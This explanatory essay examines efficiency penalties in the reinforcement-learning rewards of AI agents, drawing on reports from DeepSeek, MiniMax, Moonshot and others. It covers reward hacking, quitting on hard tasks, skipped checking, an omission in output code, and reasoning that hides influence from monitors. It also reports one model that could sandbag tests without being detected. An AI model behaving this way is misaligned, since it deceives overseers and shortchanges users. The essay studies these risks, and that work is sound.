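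The formula doesn't make the speed reward conditional on success, so a fast failure can earn it. Suppose β is 0.1 and h falls in a straight line from 1 for an instant finish to 0 at the baseline time. On the hard bug, quitting at once earns 0.10, while patch-and-test earns 0.09 on average if it takes exactly the baseline time. With β below 0.09, patch-and-test would earn more. MiniMax doesn't report the value of β or the shape of h, so outsiders can't tell how strong the incentive to quit was.

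Elapsed time is also a noisy measure, because the same rollout takes longer when the servers are busy, which the agent can't control. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek avoids most of this noise in a mode where a lead agent hands parts of a job to teammates. DeepSeek estimates the time each step takes from token counts at fixed processing speeds, plus the measured running time of the tools. The "derived latency" is the total time for the longest chain of steps that had to happen in sequence. If two teammates work in parallel for ten and six minutes and the lead agent then spends two minutes combining the results, the derived latency is 12 minutes, although the agents did 18 minutes of work.

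This measure suits a customer who is waiting but does little for one who pays by the token. The teammate who finished in six minutes could have searched pointlessly for three more minutes without changing the derived latency. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduces a similar system, Agent Swarm, which splits a task into parts and runs them in parallel. The difference between saving time and saving tokens therefore matters for more than one developer.

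DeepSeek's reward for the team mode combines the latency penalty with the task reward and a bonus for delegating work and exchanging messages. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild whole programs, teams succeeded in 30.0% of attempts within eight hours and single agents in 20.4%. Teams also led at every shorter deadline. But DeepSeek calls these results preliminary and compares the best team configurations it observed with the best single-agent ones. A team can also do more work than one agent in the same number of hours. The results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of the latency penalty.

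Training software can favour rollouts that finish quickly even when the reward has no explicit efficiency term. DeepSeek generates rollouts continuously and updates the model as soon as enough of them have finished. Short rollouts finish first, so they dominate the early batches. To correct for this, DeepSeek can limit how many rollouts from each dataset run at once and discard short ones that finish early.

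### One model with a choice of prices

A single price has to suit every customer, but customers differ in how much a correct answer is worth to them. DeepSeek handles this by training the model at several prices and letting the user choose among them. The system prompt contains an effort level between 1 and 100, and the reward for each response includes this penalty:

> penalty = price × reasoning tokens ÷ reference length, up to a maximum of C
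>
> price = k₀ × e^(−(effort − lowest effort) ÷ τ)

The constant k₀ is the penalty at the lowest effort level used in training, and τ (tau) sets how quickly the penalty falls as effort rises. If τ were 25, the penalty would be 37% as large at effort 75 as at effort 50, and 14% as large at effort 100. DeepSeek samples several responses to each task at each effort level and compares a response only with others at the same level, so a long high-effort response is never judged against a short low-effort one.

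The exponential formula makes the setting behave predictably. The best length for a response is the point where one more token raises the chance of success by exactly what it costs. Suppose each extra token helps less than the last, with its benefit falling by the same fraction every so many tokens. Cutting the price by a fixed fraction then adds a fixed number of tokens:

> extra tokens ≈ (s ÷ τ) × increase in effort

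Here s measures how slowly the benefit of further reasoning fades. With s = 5,000 and τ = 25, raising the user's effort setting by 25 adds about 5,000 tokens. The same change adds about 10,000 tokens on a problem where the benefit fades half as fast, so raising the setting adds more reasoning where reasoning continues to help. DeepSeek presents this as an approximation, and it no longer applies once a response reaches the maximum penalty.

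The maximum penalty also limits the incentive to give up. If C is 0.1, an attempt with more than a 10% chance of success always scores better on average than giving up, however long it takes. Below 10%, a short failure can still score highest, because DeepSeek also penalizes failed responses for length. Once the penalty reaches its maximum, further tokens don't increase it.

DeepSeek tested the trained model at different settings:

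| Benchmark | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.4% | 90.6% |

The higher setting used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens. Settings between 60 and 80 reached most of the top setting's accuracy with less than half of its tokens, and the last step to 100 made agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for little improvement. The gains varied widely between tasks. Going from 25 to 100 raised accuracy from 25.3% to 65.6% on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, but by only 1.3 points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

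For agents, the effort setting controls token use more reliably than it controls success. DeepSeek ran the same model inside three agent programs on the two coding benchmarks. Tokens rose with effort in all six combinations. Success rose overall, but in most combinations it plateaued or dipped at intermediate settings. DeepSeek also says that effort control learned on single responses transfers to long agent runs, but these results don't test that claim because the training applied the penalty to agent tasks too.

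Customers can choose among three effort presets, low (50), high (75) and max (100). Even the low preset is well above the lowest effort DeepSeek tested.

All these figures come from one trained model at different settings. They show that a user can accept lower accuracy to use fewer tokens, but not whether the penalty lowered accuracy at full effort. Testing that would require a second model trained without the penalty.

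Moonshot AI offers a similar choice for its larger model, K3. At launch, the company made maximum effort the default and promised low and high settings in later updates (*Kimi K3*, 2026). Its API documentation page *use thinking effort* now lists all three, with maximum effort still the default.

A developer could also produce such settings by training a separate expert model for each effort level, then training a single model to imitate them all (distillation). Because each expert would learn only one level, strong pressure to be brief at low effort couldn't affect high-effort behaviour during reinforcement learning. It could still do so during distillation, and several training runs cost more than one.

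### Penalties for bad tool calls

The K2 team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence took a narrower approach in *K2-Horizon* (2026). They trained five copies of their largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, as experts in different kinds of work and then merged the experts into one model. The three experts that used tools lost reward for calls that were malformed, named a nonexistent tool or repeated an earlier call.

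The team lists two penalty values for each of these experts: −0.3 and −0.05 for knowledge work, and −0.3 and −0.1 for both tool use and search. The knowledge-work expert could lose reward in any rollout, while the other two could lose it only in correct rollouts. The settings for the reasoning and instruction-following experts specify no tool-call penalty.

This scheme doesn't penalize valid new calls, so applying it to failed rollouts is less risky than applying a per-call penalty. A failing agent can reduce a per-call penalty only by making fewer calls, but it can also reduce this one by writing its calls correctly. The penalty can therefore teach the agent something useful even if every rollout in a group fails. However, an agent that stops early also has fewer chances to make a mistake, so some incentive to quit remains.

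The K2 team recorded how the three experts changed during reinforcement learning:

| Expert | Task reward before penalties | Rollouts with an invalid call | Tokens per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 69.3% to 80.3% | 32.2% to 0.10% | 27,100 to 35,900 |
| Tool use | 47.3% to 53.0% | almost none throughout | 10,700 to 18,300 |
| Search | 55.4% to 61.8% | 28.6% to 0.73% | 53,700 to 62,000 |

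The knowledge-work and search experts nearly stopped making invalid calls (malformed calls and calls to tools that don't exist, but not repeated calls), mostly within the first 20 to 30 updates. The penalties probably helped, but a reward for task success alone might also have removed many of these calls, because an invalid call wastes a turn and can make the task fail.

None of the experts became economical with tokens. The knowledge-work expert cut its turns from 20.0 to 14.1, but each turn got longer. The tool-use expert increased its turns from 13.4 to 19.3. About 84% of the tokens in a search rollout were text the tools returned, so most of that expert's token growth was extra material to read. Long rollouts also finish later and land in later batches, which may exaggerate the growth.

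The training algorithm may also have contributed. The K2 team keep the division by length, which Cursor dropped, because it stops long rollouts from dominating an update, but it also favours long failures over short ones.

Because the search expert's rollouts grew longer, more of them ran out of room in its 96,000-token context window (22.4%, up from 14.3%). The task reward in the table excludes these rollouts. With them counted as failures, the expert's average rose only from 47.6% to 47.9%. Such an agent might benefit from a penalty on token use, or from tools that return less text.

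The K2 team also separated the knowledge-work expert's gains in task reward from its gains from avoiding penalties. After subtracting penalties, its average reward rose by 21.3 points, from 58.9% to 80.2%. Task reward rose by only 11 points, so about half of the increase came from cleaner tool calls. A rising reward curve can similarly mislead any developer who adds an efficiency term, and plotting task reward separately is an easy way to avoid this.

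Long training on agent tasks left the team's smaller models prone to repeating themselves in loops. The team addressed this waste outside the reward, with a short final stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, which it built from the models' own loops.

### How the choices compare

| Model or recipe | Resource priced | Form | Failures charged? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | Answer length | Score relative to the group's shortest and longest answers | Only longer ones | Reinforcement learning, after a period without it |
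| DAPO | Length close to the limit | Penalty that grows inside a margin | Yes | Reinforcement learning |
| Composer 2 | Tokens, tool calls and turns | Penalty that rises ever more slowly | Not specified | Reinforcement learning |
| MiniMax-M2 | Elapsed time | Reward that falls with time relative to a baseline | No exemption in the formula | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Reasoning tokens | Linear penalty with a maximum, priced by effort level | Yes | Reinforcement learning, before distillation |
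| DeepSeek's team mode | Longest chain of dependent steps | Penalty | Not specified | Reinforcement learning |
| K2-Horizon | Malformed, unknown and repeated calls | Penalties for errors | Knowledge work only | Reinforcement learning of experts, before merging |

All four developers with reports from 2026 factor the agent's conduct or resource use into the reward. None uses a constant penalty per token or call. Cursor's penalty per token or call falls as the work gets longer, DeepSeek's depends on the user's setting and is capped, and the K2 team penalizes only bad calls. A constant penalty works poorly when tasks vary widely in difficulty, and commercial agents face a very wide range of tasks.

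Gating the penalty on success is rarer among developers of large models than in the research on smaller models. The only clear case is the K2 team's penalty for tool use and search, while DeepSeek penalizes every response. Stronger models less often fail every rollout on a task, which reduces the risk that penalizing failures teaches them to give up. This may be why DeepSeek can use an ungated penalty, but it doesn't report a comparison with a gated one.

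The use of an efficiency term in training a released model is weak evidence that the term helped. DeepSeek's model, which was trained with a penalty, scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, level with leading closed models. This suggests that such a term is compatible with good results at that scale, but without it the model might have scored higher or used almost as few tokens. Developers also tend to describe what they kept, though Cursor does report that ignoring overlong rollouts brought no benefit. To measure what a term contributes, a developer would have to train the same model twice from the same starting point, with and without the term, and compare success and token use. That is expensive for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

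The largest closed laboratories publish much less about their rewards. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models with effort settings, and anyone can measure how many tokens a model uses at each setting, but those measurements don't show how the company produced the settings. A reward that penalizes token use, like DeepSeek's, could produce them, but so could fine-tuning on responses of different lengths or distilling separate experts into one model.

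## What agents give up when they are paid to be economical

A grader checks only part of what a developer wants from an agent. A test suite can show that a patch passes, but not whether the agent looked for side effects, asked about an unclear request or left reasoning that a person can follow. Under a success-only reward, this work doesn't affect the score, so an agent that already does it may well continue. An efficiency term penalizes the work, and if the grader doesn't measure its benefit, the agent scores higher by skipping it.

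### A weak grader lowers the safe price

Suppose the tests for the invented bug are incomplete. They pass the quick patch in 88% of attempts, although it is right in only 70%. Suppose also that they miss only mistakes the agent would have found by testing its own patch, so their verdict on the other two strategies is accurate. With a price of 0.005 per call, the average rewards are:

| Strategy | Correct | Passes the weak tests | Additive penalty | Gated reward |
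|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patch (5 calls) | 70% | 88% | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| Patch and test (12 calls) | 90% | 90% | 0.840 | 0.846 |
| Exhaustive search (40 calls) | 92% | 92% | 0.720 | 0.736 |

With a reward for success alone, patch-and-test still scores 2 points higher than the quick patch. Adding an efficiency term reverses that order under both designs. Applying the term only when a patch passes doesn't help, because wrong patches can pass too.

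With accurate tests, 0.005 would have been a cautious choice, since the quick patch would earn only 0.675 under the additive penalty. What changed is how much checking appears to be worth:

> highest safe price = rise in pass rate from checking ÷ extra calls that checking takes

With accurate tests, the limit was 0.029. The weak tests show a rise of only 0.02 for the seven extra calls, and the limit drops to 0.0029. (With the gate, it drops from 0.027 to 0.0031.)

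Tests are most dangerous when they miss the same things a hasty agent misses. If they instead passed 60% of wrong patches regardless of the strategy that produced them, patch-and-test would pass 96% of the time, and the limit would be 0.011.

The number of bugs fixed per hundred falls from 90 to 70, and about one passing patch in five is wrong. The developer could easily mistake this for a success, because the pass rate slips only from 90% to 88% while calls fall from 12 to 5. One way to catch the problem is to have somebody review a sample of passing patches from short and long rollouts before setting the penalty for calls. If patches from short rollouts are wrong more often, the grader undervalues the extra calls.

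### Checking

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Once an agent had a complete solution, it tried to verify it at least once in 99.5% of cases on average. Many wrong solutions still passed the check, and when a check correctly exposed an error, the agents repaired it in only 49% of cases. The best model repaired 76% and the worst 24%.

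A penalty on each call discourages checking more easily when an agent is poor at repair, because a check raises the reward only if the agent finds an error and fixes it. Thirty percent of quick patches are wrong. If checking takes seven calls and catches every error, an agent that repairs 49% of them gains about 0.15 in expected reward, and a penalty above 0.021 per call outweighs that gain. An agent that repairs every error would keep checking up to a penalty of 0.043. So as the penalty rises, the agents that are worst at repair stop checking first, and then they get no practice at repairing the errors they would have found.

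Agents check much less between edits. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that seven models on Terminal-Bench followed 7% to 17% of their editing turns with a recognised checking command before the next edit, including checks in the same turn as the edit. When the software issued a reminder after an edit, they ran a check within two turns in 58% to 72% of cases. The two studies are compatible if agents leave most of their checking to the end. The response to reminders also suggests that the models know how to check sooner but don't do so unprompted.

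Neither study compared agents trained with an efficiency term to agents trained without one, so the two studies provide a baseline for that experiment but don't estimate the term's effect.

Experiments on small reasoning models without tools come closer to testing this. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a LessWrong post, Luc Feron and a co-author trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a gated length penalty. Before and after training, they gave the model a 2,500-token text containing one misspelt word and asked it to count the spelling mistakes. The original model worked through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time, compared with 84% for the trained model. In half of the trained model's wrong answers, its reasoning began with a plan to check paragraph by paragraph, and it found no mistakes. When told to work step by step, it went back to checking word by word.

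The model seems to have learned to skip careful checking. But the comparison is with the model before any training, so the mathematics training itself may have caused part of the drop. With about 100 attempts per model, chance could also explain some of it.

A second test in the write-up has a better control, a copy of the model that went through 100 updates without a length penalty. The models had to move a method out of a class and return the full code. The most heavily penalised model often wrote the new function, copied the class up to the place where the old method had been, and stopped. On the two tasks where its accuracy fell sharply, none of the methods it left out needed changing. When the researchers reordered the methods so that a later one needed an edit, the model's performance recovered completely.

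The write-up treats this as a mild kind of laziness because the model still made every change that mattered. But a user who pasted the result over the original file would lose whatever the model had left out. A judge model that read the chain of thought couldn't detect that the model was going to leave anything out. The penalised model had also trained for 60 more updates than the control, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference between them.

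### Evidence and questions

If the grader compares only final answers, a penalty on searches makes a correct guess earn more reward than a correct answer the agent looked up. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a model can guess a fact correctly 80% of the time, and three searches raise that to 85%. At any penalty above 0.017 per search, guessing earns more on average, but none of the model's correct answers will have a source. CARE-PO addresses this problem by penalizing missing evidence.

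In the *ToolSciVer* experiment, accuracy rose while the efficiency factor reduced tool calls, so an efficiency term need not make answers less accurate. But accuracy doesn't show whether a correct answer was supported by evidence or was a lucky guess. Measuring that would require comparing two agents that differ only in the efficiency term, and counting how many of each agent's correct answers are based on something it opened.

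Asking the user is harder to study because many training environments have no user. Wang, Xie, Ye and their colleagues trained agents that had search tools or code interpreters but no user to clarify a vague request, so their experiments can't show whether rewarding efficiency discourages agents from asking questions.

Whether an agent learns to stop asking clarifying questions probably depends more on its training environment than on the size of the penalty per message. Suppose a bug report has two plausible readings, and the agent picks the right one 60% of the time. If a simulated user answers questions during training, and asking raises the pass rate to 95%, the agent should ask at any penalty below 0.35 per message, given a reward of 1 for passing. If nobody answers, asking can only lower the reward, so even a tiny penalty teaches the agent to guess.

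The choice of which actions to penalize also matters. If a developer penalizes tool calls but not messages, the agent loses less reward by asking the user for a file name than by running the command that would find it. Users may then get more questions than they want, and the questions may be worse.

### Readable reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers or acts, and a person or another model can read that text for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that this can work because a model needs the text as working memory on hard tasks and may tend to think out loud on easier ones. They warn that a length penalty might lead a model to skip important reasoning steps, but they report no experiment on this.

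Their distinction suggests that an efficiency penalty should first remove the reasoning that a model writes only out of habit, even if a monitor relies on it. Reasoning that the model needs can persist under a moderate penalty because it raises the success rate.

The most detailed test is by Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using three kinds of length pressure. ThinkPrune cuts an answer off at a fixed limit and rewards it only if it is correct by then. L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalizes answers that are longer or shorter. The Kimi k1.5 score compares each answer's length with the others in its group. They tested L1 at three target lengths, for a total of 15 combinations of model and setting.

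They first measured faithfulness, meaning how far the reasoning helps somebody predict what the model will do in a similar case. A predictor model sees one question and the trained model's answer to it, then guesses the trained model's answer to a related question, once without the reasoning and once with it:

> faithfulness = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

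If the reasoning raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, it has removed 30% of the errors, and the score is 30%. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations, but length was a poor guide to how much:

| Model and length pressure | Cut in reasoning length | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, group comparison | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
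| Qwen3-8B, group comparison | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

Most of the loss came from models that had become less consistent. If a model answers the same question differently on different tries, no explanation can make it predictable. Given patient records, the untrained Olmo model predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and predicted no diabetes for 99% of the rest. After L1 training, at the middle target length, it predicted diabetes in about half of the attempts for prediabetic patients and a quarter of those for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning had barely changed and still named glucose as the main factor, but its decisions no longer followed that reasoning reliably.

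Lewis-Lim and colleagues then measured monitorability using Guan and colleagues' method from *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). They added a cue to the question, such as the user's political views or a claim that most colleagues favour a certain wrong diagnosis, and tested whether a monitor that read only the chain of thought could detect when the cue had changed the answer. The score has a maximum of 1 and drops if the monitor misses real influence or reports influence where there is none.

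Flattery of the user stayed easy to detect. No trained model's score fell by more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. Admitting that a user's views mattered takes a single sentence, so leaving it out saves little. On the medical questions, most models also lost 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with a target of 512 tokens, which lowered all three models' scores by more than 0.2 and took Qwen3-4B from 0.87 to 0.62. With that target, Qwen3-8B left the cue out of its reasoning in 40% of the responses that followed the cue, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion it had reached on clinical grounds.

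The three L1 targets are settings of one trained model, so the difference between them comes from the length requested in the prompt, which is good evidence that heavy compression hides influence. The comparisons with the untrained models are weaker evidence, because training on mathematics could itself change consistency. Some of the flattery tests put the cue in a tool's output, but the study didn't cover complex work by agents.

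Other experiments point the other way. In the LessWrong write-up, models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. When the hint changed the answer, the reasoning stated this dependence more often the stronger the length penalty was. The pattern held in comparison with control runs without a penalty, and among answers of equal length. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, found the opposite with some of the same models, but it counted any mention of the hint, even when the model then claimed to reason independently.

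*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that letting a 1.5-billion-parameter model write longer responses in training made it less monitorable in most domains, perhaps because long reasoning is more diffuse. But Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a study by Kaufmann and colleagues in which a length penalty reduced monitorability on toy tasks.

It seems that moderate shortening does little harm to monitoring and may help it, while very heavy shortening can harm it substantially. How the developer applies the pressure to shorten seems to matter as much as how much text it removes. The damage may be repairable, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training aimed at monitorability restored much of what compression had removed.

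Newer and larger models give more reason for concern about monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. The overview doesn't mention length penalties as a cause.

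Outside debate about Astra has focused on its architecture. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts objected to its looped Transformer, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until models reasoned without any readable steps. Astra's decline is therefore not evidence about efficiency terms in the reward.

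### Costs that move instead of falling

An agent can also satisfy an efficiency term by using more of something the term doesn't count. In the Apple and Oxford study, agents made more calls per step when steps were scarce. K2-Horizon's knowledge-work expert took fewer turns but used more tokens overall. An agent penalized for calls can reason for longer or guess instead.

Even the unit used to measure length can create a loophole. Lewis-Lim and colleagues mention an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues in which models penalized for word count learned to reason in Chinese. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a simple word counter may count a whole sentence as one word.

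Tokens are a less safe unit than they seem, because a lower token count can come with a higher bill even though providers charge for tokens. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, tested tools that compress what a coding agent reads. Their main comparison covers 2,908 runs of Claude Code on 103 tasks with three models and uses the amounts the provider charged. The most aggressive compressor removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool output, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Across tasks, the correlation between the cut in tool output and the change in the bill was only 0.15.

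Where the money went explains most of this. About 80% of the bill was for storing context in the provider's cache and rereading it. In a breakdown of 1,212 sessions, the system prompt and tool definitions accounted for 75% of the cost and tool output for 3.3%, so removing 38.4% of the tool output saves only about 1.3% of the total. Compression also sometimes made the agent search again, run more tests or take more turns, and every extra turn resends the whole context.

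Weinberger and Hozez estimate what a piece of tool output costs over a run:

> cost per token = input price × (1.25 + 0.1 × number of later calls that reread it)

The runs averaged about 4.5 turns, so a token from the first turn cost 1.6 times the ordinary input price. If 39 later calls reread that token, it would cost 5.15 times the ordinary price. Tool output should therefore matter more to the cost of long runs, and compressing it might save money there.

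Both researchers work at PointFive, a company that sells software for managing AI costs, and the company states in its announcement that the study is not independent research (PointFive, 2026). PointFive had some reason to hope for savings, because the study included its own experimental compressor. But it also concludes that customers need better visibility into their spending, which it sells. The experiment changed what agents read at the time of use and involved no training, but it still gives developers a reason to put the estimated bill, including cache charges, in the reward if the efficiency term is meant to save money.

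Weinberger and Hozez recommend comparing systems by total cost divided by the number of successes. This ratio includes extra turns and failed runs, but it would make a poor training target. On the invented bug, the quick patch takes 7.1 calls per correct fix and patch-and-test takes 13.3, so the quick patch scores better even with perfect tests, no matter how much a fix is worth. With the weak tests, the quick patch appears to take only 5.7 calls per fix.

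### When a price prevents needless work

Leaving efficiency out of the reward also has risks. An agent that can't fix a bug in the obvious file may change unrelated settings, install packages or restart services. Each attempt has a small chance of making the tests pass, and a reward based only on success doesn't penalize the extra attempts.

If each action subtracts 0.005 from the reward, an action is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of passing by at least half a percentage point. A gated reward restrains a stuck agent much less, but the additive penalty also teaches agents to quit hard tasks. A developer therefore can't get the full restraint without some of this quitting.

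An efficiency term can also correct a grader that overrates long work. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) compared training on general questions with and without a length penalty. Without the penalty, the model's answers grew rapidly while its reasoning stayed about the same length, which the paper describes as reward hacking in favour of longer responses. With it, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers stayed shorter than they did without the penalty.

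The same thing could happen with the invented bug. Suppose the grader is a model that passes 99% of exhaustive searches because they look thorough, although only 92% are right, but grades the other strategies accurately. A success-only reward then favours exhaustive search over patch-and-test by 9 points. Any efficiency penalty between about 0.0032 and 0.029 makes patch-and-test the best strategy again. A penalty of 0.005 helps when the grader overrates effort but hurts when it overrates haste, so a developer has to know which way the grader errs.

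A length penalty does not harm everything the grader doesn't score. The LessWrong write-up compared versions of Qwen3-4B trained with and without a penalty on 100 ordinary chat requests. A judge model rated them very similar in hallucination, confusion, tone and the amount of information they gave. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, overall compliance differed little, but the penalised versions gave terser refusals and explained them less often.

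### Why fewer steps can do more harm

A penalty per step is an unreliable way to make an agent safer. An agent that does less has fewer chances to break something, but the number of steps is a poor guide to the damage each one does. Liu and Li point out that reading and writing data can take the same number of tokens, though only the write can destroy anything. They also distinguish writes that an agent can undo with some extra tokens from those it can't undo.

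Suppose an agent has to free up disk space. It can delete a folder in one call, or use three calls to list the contents, back them up elsewhere and delete the folder. If the grader checks only the free space, both approaches pass, and a penalty of 0.005 per call gives the careless one 0.01 more reward. Reading 40 files at one call each would incur a penalty of 0.20, which is 40 times the penalty for the deletion, even though reading changes nothing.

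To limit side effects, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalizing an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Deleting the only copy of a folder puts every situation with that folder out of reach, so the agent is penalized even though the deletion takes one step. Alexander Turner and colleagues penalize changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, again compared with doing nothing. Reading 40 files should add almost no penalty under either method.

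Impact penalties are much harder to compute than a count of calls, because the developer has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Doing nothing also usually carries no penalty, so an agent under a heavy impact penalty may refuse useful work, just as an agent under a high penalty per call may quit. For a coding agent, a simpler protection is to require a person's approval for actions it can't undo, and to exclude backups and approval requests from the efficiency term.
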